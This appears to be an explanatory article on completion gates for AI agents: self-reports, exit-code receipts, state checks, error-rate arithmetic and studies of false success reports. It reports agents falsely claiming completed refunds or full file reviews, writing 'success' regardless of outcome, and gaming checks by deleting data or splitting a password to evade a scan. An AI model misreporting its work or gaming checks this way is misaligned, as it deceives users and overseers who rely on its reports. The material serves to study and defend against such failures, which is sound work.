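# When to accept an AI agent's "done": self-report, exit-code receipts and checks of the resulting state

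## Final statuses, receipts and checks of the result: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. The software feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. People use agents to write code, book flights and look after servers, often without watching each step. At the end, the agent reports how the task went, usually that it is done. The software can accept that report, require a record that the right command ran and succeeded, or check for the result itself, such as the file, the booking or the running server. Each of these policies can accept work that isn't done or reject work that is.

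### How a run works and how it ends

A language model produces only text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, carries out the calls, runs the loop of model responses and tool calls, and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together.

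The UT Austin lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* trace one step by a coding agent. The model asks for `pytest -q`, a command that runs a project's tests. The harness checks that its rules allow the command and passes it to the operating system, which runs it as a process. The printed result ("2 failed, 14 passed") and the exit code 1, the number the process returned when it ended, then go into the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. Nothing on disk changes until the harness runs something. The harness can therefore keep a first-hand record of each command and how it ended, whatever the model later writes about it.

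By default, the model determines when the loop stops. In OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent Codex, the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message may also be a question. Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation gives the same rule for its own toolkit, and the manual for another toolkit, Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, classes the model's end of turn as "the normal successful termination". Other harnesses provide a finish tool. For example, the robot agents in *From Language to Action* (2026) end a task by calling a tool named End-Task.

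An agent can stop without completing its task. GitHub's *agent loop* documentation for its Copilot agent describes one signal for "the loop has ended" and another for "the task is complete", with very different guarantees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) covers 1,750 recorded runs of four models. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an external test counted 44% of them as solved.

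An agent's *final status* is its closing statement on a task. Four values cover most cases: done, failed, blocked (something outside the agent's control, such as a missing permission, stopped it) and unverified (the agent did the work but could not confirm the result). Some harnesses read the status from free prose and others from a fixed field, which is easier for a program to read but is still filled in by the agent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which agents write "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them from the analysis.

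### One backup under three policies

Suppose a company has an agent make a nightly backup of its database, and the agent does so with this command:

`pg_dump db | gzip > backup.gz`

`pg_dump` exports a PostgreSQL database, here as a script of SQL commands that would rebuild it. The pipe (`|`) feeds that script into `gzip`, which compresses it, and `>` writes the compressed output to a file. One night the database server drops the connection halfway through the export.

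Each program then behaves as specified. The shell, the program that interprets the command line, opens `backup.gz` before `gzip` starts. Under the POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024), this kind of redirection creates an empty file if none exists and empties any existing one, so if last night's good backup had the same name, it is already gone. `pg_dump` fails, returns a nonzero number and sends its error message to standard error, a separate channel that this pipe does not carry. `gzip` receives half a script, but the input ends just as a complete script would, so it compresses what it has and returns 0. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash shell's manual, a pipeline's exit status is by default that of its last command. That command is `gzip`, so the shell returns 0 and the agent writes "backup complete".

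Under a *self-report policy* the harness accepts the final status on the agent's word. It accepts "backup complete" and the run is over.

A stricter harness requires a *receipt*, which is a record, separate from the agent's prose, that a given action ran and how it ended. The most common kind is an *exit-code receipt*, which holds a command and the number it returned, where 0 conventionally means success. Here the receipt correctly records that the backup command returned 0, and the agent did not forge or misread anything, but the harness still accepts a broken backup.

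A *desired-state check* is a read-only test of whether the result the user asked for now exists, regardless of what the command did. The exact yes-or-no condition it evaluates is its *predicate*. The choice of predicate matters because a damaged backup can pass some checks. On the night of the failure, `backup.gz` exists, is not empty and decompresses without error, because `gzip` ran correctly. The damage shows only when the check loads the backup into a scratch database (leaving the original and the backup file untouched) and inspects the loaded data.

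Even that test can miss a failure. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, `psql`, the program that replays the script, continues after an SQL error unless the user sets ON_ERROR_STOP. A script cut off between two statements contains no SQL error at all. A useful predicate would have to specify the database's contents, for example that every expected table is present and that the orders table includes yesterday's last order. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), which compared completion policies on a live data service, states that the guarantee covers only what the predicate checks. In its design, an operator fixes the predicate before the agent receives the task and a separate program evaluates it outside the agent's session, so the agent neither writes the predicate nor supplies the evidence.

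The exit code would have caught this failure if Bash's `pipefail` option had been on. With that option, a pipeline returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, and 0 only if all of them succeeded. The receipt would have held a non-zero number, and the harness would have refused the backup with almost no extra work. PostgreSQL's *pg_dump* manual page also lists options that compress the output and write the file directly, which removes the need for a pipe. This failure comes from a default setting, but exit codes can also mislead for reasons that `pipefail` does not fix. The same manual page warns that `pg_dump` is generally not the right choice for regular backups of production databases. Checking the resulting file does not address that objection, which is to the method itself.

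Some harnesses use a *transcript judge*, a second language model that rules on whether a run succeeded by reading the agent's messages and the tools' output. It does not inspect the resulting state. On the night of the failure, the transcript would have contained an exit code of zero, the agent's confident closing line and, if the harness captured standard error, the one message that revealed the failure.

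Every harness applies its policy at a *completion gate*, the step where the agent proposes to finish and the harness accepts the work, returns it to the agent or ends the run. Jarmak's scheme has a gate at the same point. A worker's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and the work counts as complete only with independently observed evidence.

### Right and wrong decisions

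Work is either done or not, and a gate either accepts it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The harness accepts | The harness refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The backup can rebuild the database** | Correct acceptance | False block |
| **The backup cannot rebuild the database** | False pass | Correct refusal |

A *false pass* means that the policy accepts work that is not done. In the example, the self-report policy and the exit-code receipt both result in a false pass, while the test restore results in a correct refusal.

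A *false block* is the opposite error, in which the policy refuses work that is done. Suppose the agent makes a good backup but puts the date in the file name, and the check looks only for `backup.gz`. The harness refuses the work even though the user never asked for a particular name. Anthropic describes a real case of this kind from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without giving a file path, and the tests assume one, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. A policy that produces many false blocks is *overblocking*. This error gets less attention than the false pass, perhaps because it looks like caution, but it leads to repeated work and finished jobs that users never receive.

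The policy makes both of these errors, but the agent makes a *false success report* when it says that a task is done and it is not. Advani's examples come from customer service. In one, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to a card, but the database has no record of either. Advani contrasts such cases with honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands over to a human. The definition does not depend on intent, so the backup agent's report counts as a false success report even though the agent had seen an exit code of zero and a human administrator might well have written the same line.

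Under a self-report policy, every false success report becomes a false pass, but under other policies either can occur without the other. If the agent writes "backup complete" and the harness rejects the backup after a test restore, there is a false report but no false pass. A broken backup can also pass without a false report, if the agent writes that the command returned 0 but that it could not confirm the export, and the harness checks only the 0. *From Language to Action* tabulates the robot agents' believed success against the actual state of a simulated world. That table resembles the one above, but it measures how well the agents judge their own work, with no gate involved.

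A check may also fail to reach an answer, a case the four outcomes don't cover. The scratch server for the test restore might be down, or the harness might lack permission to read the file. If the harness counts a missing answer as a pass, it will accept every broken backup during an outage of the checking system. Counting it as a failure would record a backup as broken without examining it, and might make the agent redo finished work. Checks therefore need a third verdict, *undetermined*, for cases in which they could not obtain enough evidence to decide.

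Orzechowski and colleagues take their verdicts, which include Fulfilled, Violated and NotDetermined, from WS-Agreement, a standard for contracts about the quality of computer services. In their system, a failed probe can never count as satisfaction. They record NotDetermined as a separate verdict, but when the work was finished they count it as a false alarm, just as they do an outright rejection. That seems fair to the user, since in both cases good work done through an agent was not accepted.

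After an undetermined verdict, the harness might wait and check again, or ask the agent for another attempt. If the retries run out and there is still no accepted evidence, the harness should stop and report that. This outcome is an *unverified ending*. It doesn't mean that the work failed, and the report lets a person know where to look.

### Where the ideas come from

Exit codes are a convention of Unix, the 1970s operating system whose command-line conventions Linux and macOS follow. Every command returns a small number when it ends. The Open Group's standard reserves 127 for a command that the shell could not find and 126 for one that it found but could not execute. Scripts can use this number to make one command depend on another. In `a && b`, for example, the shell runs `b` only if `a` returned 0. A single number is usually enough for this, but pipelines were an early problem because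 a pipeline normally returns only its last command's code. According to Weeks, in *Add set -o pipefail*, a proposal to the body that maintains the POSIX standard, the `pipefail` option first appeared in the KornShell in 1998 and spread to Bash and others. Weeks argued that most pipelines in scripts are written on the assumption that every command will succeed, not just the last. The 2024 edition of the standard includes the option, but a script still has to turn it on.

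The predicate comes from the *postcondition* in design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s along with the programming language Eiffel. A postcondition is a statement of what must be true when a routine returns, however the routine is written. For example, after a withdrawal of 50 from an account, the balance must be 50 lower than before. Orzechowski and colleagues credit design by contract with the idea of fixing this condition in advance, and their gate applies it at the end of an agent's task instead of at the end of a routine.

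The practice of comparing a declared state with the actual one comes from tools for managing servers. An operator of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, might declare that three copies of a web server should be running. Kubernetes then keeps counting the copies and starts or stops some whenever the number is wrong. Terraform, which sets up cloud resources from a written configuration, can compare that configuration with what exists and, on request, report the result as an exit code: 0 for no difference, 2 for a difference and 1 for an error. Here the exit-code receipt records the result of a state check, with a separate code for when the check could not be completed.

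These tools have one advantage over a harness, because their users write the desired state in a form that a program can evaluate. An agent usually starts from a sentence such as "back up the database every night", which somebody has to turn into a predicate. Orzechowski and colleagues did this with one template per type of task and an operator to confirm the details. They treat deriving a predicate from a free-form request as a separate problem.

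## How a completion gate works and how its errors add up

Once somebody has written a predicate, the harness still needs a procedure for using it. A completion gate can follow this short loop, where m is the number of attempts it allows:

```
attempts_left = m
fault = none

repeat:
    the agent works on the task (and on the fault, if there is one)
        until it proposes to finish
    attempts_left = attempts_left - 1

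    verdict, fault = check(resulting state)
    while verdict is UNDETERMINED and rechecks remain:
        wait, then run the check again

    if verdict is PASS:           end the run as ACCEPTED
    if verdict is UNDETERMINED:   end the run as UNVERIFIED
    if attempts_left is 0:        end the run as UNVERIFIED
```

In the backup example, the test restore finds no orders table, so the check returns fail. The harness adds the fault ("orders table missing") to the model's context, and the agent has two of its three attempts left. The agent exports the database again, the check finds yesterday's last order, and the run ends as accepted. If all three attempts had failed, the run would have ended as unverified, with the last fault recorded. The agent's closing message triggers the check but does not affect the verdict. A self-report policy is the same loop with a check that always returns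 pass.

In this loop, an undetermined verdict leads to another check, not another attempt, but it can be hard to tell from a failure. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which combines proofs about completion gates with its own tests, gives the example of a check that cannot parse a file. If the agent wrote the file, the work is faulty and the agent should try again. If the file is the check's own reference data, nothing the agent does will help and the run should stop. The error message may be identical in both cases, so the paper distinguishes them by who owns the file. Before the run, whoever sets up the task lists the files that the agent must not change. The check may return "incapacity", the paper's term for an undetermined verdict, only if one of those files is missing or unreadable or if the harness called the check wrongly. If the agent's own file is empty or malformed,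 the check must judge the work rather than return "incapacity".

Before this rule, 24 of the checks returned incapacity for empty or malformed files that the agent had produced, so runs stopped when a retry might have fixed the problem. This also distorted tests of the gates. Of 233 deliberately altered files, 84 were left out of the count as "not judged", and the false-pass rate for the rest looked perfect.

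Their loop also stops in two other cases. If the agent has changed a protected file, the loop ends the run before the check can use that file. It also ends the run after a set number of attempts in which nothing changed. With a limit of ten attempts and this number set to three, a worker that never changed anything used three attempts instead of ten.

### Error rates over several attempts

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, α the chance that the check passes wrong work (the false-pass rate) and β the chance that it refuses right work (the false-block rate). Assume for now that these chances stay the same on every attempt, that attempts are independent of one another and that the check always reaches a verdict. The gate can accept an attempt because it is right and the check passes it, or because it is wrong and the check passes it anyway. The chance of acceptance per attempt is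 the sum of the two:

a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The run reaches attempt k only if the gate refused all the earlier ones, which has a chance of (1 − a)^(k−1). Adding up these chances for attempts 1 to m gives the mean number of attempts:

mean attempts = (1 − (1 − a)^m) / a

Each attempt that takes place has a chance of (1 − p)α of ending the run in a false pass. The share of runs that end this way is therefore (1 − p)α times the mean number of attempts:

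false passes = ((1 − p)α / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^m)

The run ends unverified if the gate refuses all m attempts, which has a chance of (1 − a)^m.

Suppose that 60% of attempts are right, the check passes 10% of wrong work and blocks 5% of right work, and the harness allows three attempts. The chance that an attempt passes the check is then a = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. False passes make up 6.2% of runs, 5.9% of runs end unverified, and the average run takes 1.54 attempts. If the harness had accepted the first attempt without a check, 40% of runs would have been false passes.

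A stricter gate might pass only 1% of wrong work but block half of all correct work. False passes then fall to 0.9% of runs, but 33.7% of runs end unverified and the average run takes 2.18 attempts. In 82% of those unverified runs, the agent produced correct work at least once and the gate rejected it.

| Policy (p = 0.6, up to three attempts) | α | β | Accepted and right | False passes | Unverified | Mean attempts |
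|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, agent always reports "done" | 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Lenient gate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 87.9% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 1.54 |
| Strict gate | 0.01 | 0.50 | 65.4% | 0.9% | 33.7% | 2.18 |
| Two independent lenient checks, both must pass | 0.01 | 0.0975 | 89.9% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 1.66 |

These rates are invented to show the arithmetic; measurements of real policies come later. The last row applies a result from *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of what harnesses cost to run. Each additional check multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by α/(1 − β), provided that the checks err independently. This factor is about 0.105 for the lenient check, so two lenient checks do better than the strict gate on every measure in the table. But running the same deterministic check twice achieves nothing, because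 it returns the same verdict on the same work. The second check has to be able to catch faults that the first would miss. For the backup, it might compare the file's size with those of recent nights.

Zhao and colleagues also derive the error and retry formulas for a gate with no limit on attempts. Under the lenient gate, 6.6% of accepted work would be wrong and the average run would take 1.64 attempts. Capping the attempts changes how many runs reach acceptance, but not the 6.6%. Errors accumulate when a job has several steps, each with its own gate. If 6.6% of accepted steps are wrong and the errors are independent, a job of ten accepted steps has a 49% chance of containing at least one wrong step.

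Retries are most dangerous when the task is impossible. With p = 0, any acceptance is a false pass, and the chance of one within m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)^m

For the lenient gate, the chance of a false pass is 27.1% with three attempts and 65% with ten. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same formula to criticise how people report reliability. A deployment that allows one attempt and another that allows ten can issue the same certificate of completion, although their chances of a false pass are very different. A receipt for completed work should therefore include the number of refused attempts before the pass.

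### When attempts are not independent

In practice, retries usually involve the same agent, task and check, so one failure often makes the next more likely.

A faulty check can block every retry. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 language models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases of right and wrong work. In earlier records for nine of the models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections, depending on the model, came from programs that rejected every case for their task. In one banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless, read-only query, and the program rejected all nine correct solutions.

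The average β doesn't show this pattern. Suppose β is 5% because the check rejects everything on one task in twenty and never rejects correct work on the others. With three attempts, 9.4% of runs end unverified, compared with 5.9% under independence. With ten attempts, the figure under independence would fall below 0.01%, but the actual figure would still be at least 5%, because the agent can't satisfy a check that rejects everything.

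Yin and colleagues suggest testing a check on a correct solution, and on other solutions the task allows, before relying on it. They did not measure how well this works, but they examined why the models' own tests had missed 16 faulty programs. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that the mistaken condition happened to allow, and in the other eight, no correct solution had ever passed but the model submitted the program anyway.

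The agent's mistakes can persist too, since an agent that misreads a task may misread it the same way each time. In an extreme case with the same average p of 0.6, the agent always gets the same 60% of tasks right and the other 40% wrong. The lenient gate then produces false passes in 10.8% of runs instead of 6.2%, and 29.2% of runs end unverified instead of 5.9%. Most agents probably fall between these two cases. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly sampled a model's answers to steps in an arithmetic chain and found that the share of wrong answers varied sharply between steps. They concluded that one constant error rate did not describe the data.

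Sometimes an agent keeps failing the gate because of a problem in the harness. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, a commercial agent reached the limit of four attempts on every task, while three other agents succeeded right away. The researchers had not given it permission to write files in the normal way, and they nearly reported its failures as a finding about the product. When they asked it to create a file, it wrote the file in a folder of its own and reported "Created and verified". The gate correctly rejected the work, but more attempts would not have helped.

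Fault messages also make attempts dependent on earlier ones, which is partly their purpose. An agent told that the orders table is missing has a better chance next time, so p should rise. But α may rise too, because the agent also learns what the check tests and may satisfy it without doing the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues think α probably varies between attempts, but they had too little data to test this.

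### Weighing a false pass against a false block

Whether a gate should be strict depends on what its mistakes cost. Let w be the chance that the work is wrong, given all the evidence so far. Let C_f be the cost of a false pass and C_b the cost of a false block. Accepting the work has an expected cost of w × C_f, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − w) × C_b. The harness should accept when the first is smaller, which is when

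w < C_b / (C_b + C_f)

If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false block, the harness should accept work only when the work has less than a 10% chance of being wrong.

In the worked example, w is 40% before any check, so accepting the agent's word makes sense only if a false pass is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false block. That may be true of a draft the user is about to read anyway. A pass from the lenient gate lowers w to 6.6%, which justifies acceptance if a false pass is up to about 14 times as bad. For the strict gate the limit is 75 times, and for two independent lenient checks it is 135. If losing the database would be a thousand times as bad for the company as repeating a backup, none of these checks is good enough.

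An undetermined verdict leaves w at 40% if its cause is unrelated to the work. Whether to accept then depends on the costs, as it did before the check.

To use the rule, the harness needs a reasonable estimate of w. Some systems have a verifier model score each of an agent's actions and use the score as a proxy for the chance of success. *E-valuator* (2025) aims to guarantee control over such verifiers' false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful, which corresponds to β. Controlling β limits how often the gate rejects finished work, but w also depends on how often the agent is right and how often the verifier misses a failure.

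The rule covers one decision at a time. In a retry loop, a false block may lead to only one more attempt, or it may contribute to an unverified ending, so it helps to compare whole runs too. Switching from the lenient gate to the strict one removes 5.3 false passes per hundred runs and adds 27.8 unverified endings. Even ignoring the extra attempts, the switch would be worthwhile only if a false pass were more than about 5.2 times as harmful as an unverified ending.

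Checks cost money as well, so a harness may not want to run one after every step of a long job. Zhao and colleagues work out how often to check when a failed check means redoing everything since the last one that passed. Let n be the number of steps, k the number between checks, ε the chance of an error in each step and c the price of a perfect check, measured in model calls. A stretch of k steps is free of errors with a chance of (1 − ε)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)^k tries on average. There are n/k stretches, and each try costs k + c, so the expected total is

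(n/k)(k + c) / (1 − ε)^k

They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic chains of 16 steps, where the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. When they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the intervals that needed the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. A check that takes few calls is therefore worth running several times during the job, but one that takes many is best left until the end. In this experiment a program could determine the correct result exactly, which is rarely possible for tasks such as writing a report.

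### What a gate can guarantee

A single loop with a limit of m attempts always stops, provided that each attempt and each check stops. A job with several steps is harder. Suppose one step exports the database, another compresses the file and a third restores it as a test. If the restore fails, the cause may be the export, even though it passed its own gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a "repair", in which a later step sends the job back to an earlier one. The earlier step and everything that depends on it then run again with their attempt counts reset.

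Each repair restores attempts, so unlimited repairs could keep the job going forever. If each step had its own repair limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other while both still appeared to have repairs left. The whole job therefore has a single repair budget, R, which is never refilled. Between repairs, each attempt reduces the number left, and each repair permanently uses up one of the R repairs, so the process has to end. The total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' attempt limits. For three steps with three attempts each and two repairs, that makes 27, which an operator can work out before the job starts. The guarantee excludes time spent waiting for human approval.

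A limit on attempts does not ensure that anything useful happens. In one reported loop, the agent program returned empty output every time because the harness had withheld a required setting. The log recorded several failed attempts, although the agent had never attempted the task. More repairs also give a weak gate more chances to produce a false pass. With three attempts per round and two repairs, an impossible step can get nine attempts. If the chance of a false pass on each attempt is α = 0.10, the overall chance rises from 27% without repairs to 61% with them.

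The paper also proves that, in its harness, a job can't end as done unless the log contains a pass from the gate for every step. No condition for acceptance depends on the agent's own report. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes most later edits detectable, but protecting the final entry requires keeping a copy of the last fingerprint elsewhere. These guarantees cover where a pass came from, while whether the work deserved to pass depends on the check.

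Some requirements, such as whether a summary is fair, are hard to check deterministically, so a harness might add a second language model as a judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend accepting work only if it passes both the deterministic check and the judge. However bad the judge is, this combined gate can't have a higher α than the deterministic check alone, because any wrong work it accepts must also have passed that check. This holds even if instructions hidden in the work cause the judge to approve it. However, β may rise, since the judge can reject good work. If either approval were enough, α could rise and β could fall, because the judge could approve work that the check had rejected.

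This proof covers single decisions on a fixed set of work. The total over a run with retries can behave differently, because refusing right work can lead to another attempt, which may be wrong and still pass. Suppose a judge catches none of the wrong work that gets past the lenient gate but refuses enough right work to raise β from 0.05 to 0.50. The false-pass rate per decision is still 10%, but the average run takes 2.10 attempts instead of 1.54, and false passes rise from 6.2% to 8.4% of runs. Such a judge would be unusually bad.

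### Empty checks and self-supplied evidence

Every condition in a check can be correct, and the check can still pass when the agent hasn't done the work. In one task from Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both total zero and no transaction would be left without a category. Deleting rows was against the instructions, but the check did not test for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check *vacuous*, a term from formal verification. It is called an *empty check* here.

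Another of their checks looked for invented legal citations by searching the document for citations to law reports on a reference list and looking up each match. An invented case in a report that was not on the list produced no match, so the check found nothing wrong. The backup check could pass in the same way if its predicate is "every table in the restored database has at least one row", since a database with no tables satisfies it.

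Yin and colleagues found similar faults in the official checks of published benchmarks. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Some tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, gave full credit when there were no tests, so a change that did nothing could pass. In another task, the check treated a web browser's failure to start as proof that a page had shown no alert, so it recorded a pass when the result was unknown.

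The remedy is to require that the thing exists before checking its properties, and if possible to specify how much of it there should be. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the accounts check to require every original transaction to remain. A minimum that is too high would cause false blocks. If the backup check expects 40 tables and the company has deliberately removed one, the check will reject every good backup until somebody updates it.

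A gate has a different defect when the agent supplies the evidence for its own work. Suppose an agent writes "214 tests passed" in a report file and the gate reads that file. The gate may apply an exact rule to the number, but the agent chose the number. A gate that read the "success" entries Advani's agents wrote into their database would have the same defect. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *self-attestation*, and requiring the evidence to exist doesn't prevent it. The harness has to obtain the value itself, for example by running the tests and counting the results.

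One paper describes three cases of self-attestation in its authors' own software. In one, the harness required a written reason for every pass. It checked whether the reason was empty by calling a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a specially made empty reason could return a false result and be accepted.

To find out how common bad gates were, they tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which includes legal, financial, medical and software work. They took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it in a known way and ran the gate again. Some of the damage was mechanical, such as emptying a file. Other damage came from five AI agents that saw the purpose of a task but not its check, and wrote changes that technically met the requirement but defeated its purpose. One agent split a password into two pieces so that a scan for exposed passwords would miss it.

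The tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review and were already in use. The paper describes all 47 as empty checks, but its breakdown is more varied. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases a gate reported that it couldn't judge work it should have refused, and in 2 it refused work that was fine.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged artifacts, which is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to about 1.8% for those kinds of damage. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the defects, so they tested the repaired gates, without further changes, on a new kind. They kept the structure of the work and removed its content, leaving headings with no text beneath them or program functions that did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such artifacts (23.3%). Three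 of the 14 passed gates that checked for required headings but not for text below them. The researchers had already fixed that fault in a similar gate but had not checked the others for it.

α therefore depends on the faults in the work as well as on the gate. With p = 0.6, β = 0.05 and three attempts, a false-pass rate of 1.8% would lead to false passes in 1.2% of runs, and a rate of 23.3% would lead to them in 13.5%. These figures don't predict how the gates would perform with real agents, because the damage was chosen for the study and nobody knows how often agents make comparable mistakes.

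Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks and gates and designed the mechanical damage themselves, and they acknowledge that all of these could miss a fault nobody on the project had thought of. The three cases of self-attestation support this concern. Two commercial AI agents found them while reviewing the code. The damage tests could not have found them, because those tests alter the agent's work and not the harness that evaluates it. The researchers did not run the tests on any other agent framework, so their results can't show whether other harnesses have better or worse gates.

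## How often agents report success falsely: studies of recorded runs

The harm done by accepting agents' self-reports depends on how often they report success falsely. Several research teams have counted false reports in recorded runs by comparing the agent's closing message with other evidence, such as the final state of a database, a hidden test or the log of the agent's tool calls. The results range from under 1% of runs to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted and the denominator it used.

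### Customer service and everyday apps

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's program had compared each run's final state with the state the task required and had found that 1,730 runs failed.

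Advani searched the agents' closing messages to the customer in those failures for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous messages that matched both lists or neither. Human labels for 200 runs matched the search results 91.5% of the time. That sample left out the ambiguous messages, so the true number of false successes may be higher. The search also doesn't identify which action a message refers to. An agent that cancels one of two bookings, truthfully reports that cancellation and forgets the other booking can get the same label as an agent that falsely reports a refund.

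| tau2-bench domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of all runs | As a share of runs ending in "done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% | about 7% |

The last two columns are calculated from Advani's counts and rounded percentages, and the last one assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success.

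Two agents can rank differently depending on whether false success reports are counted as a share of failed runs or of all runs. Suppose one agent fails in 2% of its runs and always claims success, while another fails in 40% and claims success in a quarter of those failures. The first agent misreports 100% of its failures and the second 25%, but a user who accepts every "done" would accept failed work in 2% of runs with the first agent and 10% with the second. The share of failures measures how candid an agent is when it fails, while the share of all runs also reflects how often it fails, and so measures the risk of relying on its self-reports.

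The last column is the one to use for a completion gate, because it estimates w, the chance that work is wrong when the agent's report is the only evidence. If w is 7%, accepting the report makes sense when a false pass is less than about 13 times as bad as a false block. But 7% is an average, and models differed widely. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the requested action must have worked, without checking the database.

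The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can also act on the system and see its state, for example by looking at the phone being repaired. This makes a false "fixed" easier to expose. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since just one domain worked this way, it had 15 false successes, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

The headline figure is much higher in the second data set, from AppWorld. The agent's status there was a database entry, so nobody had to interpret prose. Advani excluded the two agent designs that always claimed success, which left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them, or 75.8%. The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times across failed and successful runs, so about 71% of those statuses were wrong. All 454 of their "fail" statuses were right.

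These runs came from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, released in 2023 and 2024. These models failed far more often than the newer ones on tau2-bench, where 82% of runs succeeded. An agent that rarely succeeds will make many false claims if it nearly always writes "success", so the 71% is a poor guide to current agents. It is more useful to know that these agents' reports of failure were credible, while their reports of success deserved little trust.

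### Unread files and claims of a complete review

An agent can also misreport how much work it did, whether or not the result is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a planning brief drawn from 519 documents. Eight proprietary models worked in their developers' own command-line harnesses, and four open-weight models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers did not break any tools, and the files fitted within the proprietary models' context windows.

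A program counted a file as read if the tool output contained at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs.

A language model then classified the claims in each agent's report, using the list of unread files. In the 774 incomplete runs, the agent admitted leaving files unread in 152, did not mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Misleading reports made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Of all 1,140 runs, 36% ended with an explicit false claim and another 19% with a report that did not mention the unread files.

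The explicit claims are firmer evidence, because a person asked for a one-page brief may reasonably skip some files, and a reader may not assume that every file was opened. Grok-4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 had fairly similar misleading rates, at 76% and 83% of incomplete runs, but Grok explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs and Sonnet in 48.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they had told readers the review was incomplete. Even when an agent truthfully reported opening every file, about a third of the defects went unreported, partly because it could open a file and read very little of it. A gate that checks only whether every file was opened would therefore still accept these reviews.

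In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take on parts of the job. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the paper concludes that subagents do not improve honesty. However, because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

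The rates describe long, tedious reviews and should not be read as the error rate of agents in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Developers now test for the same behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe how the models were tested, include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These measurements concern the model's conduct, so even a low score would not give the false-pass rate of a harness that uses the model, because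 that rate also depends on how often the work is wrong.

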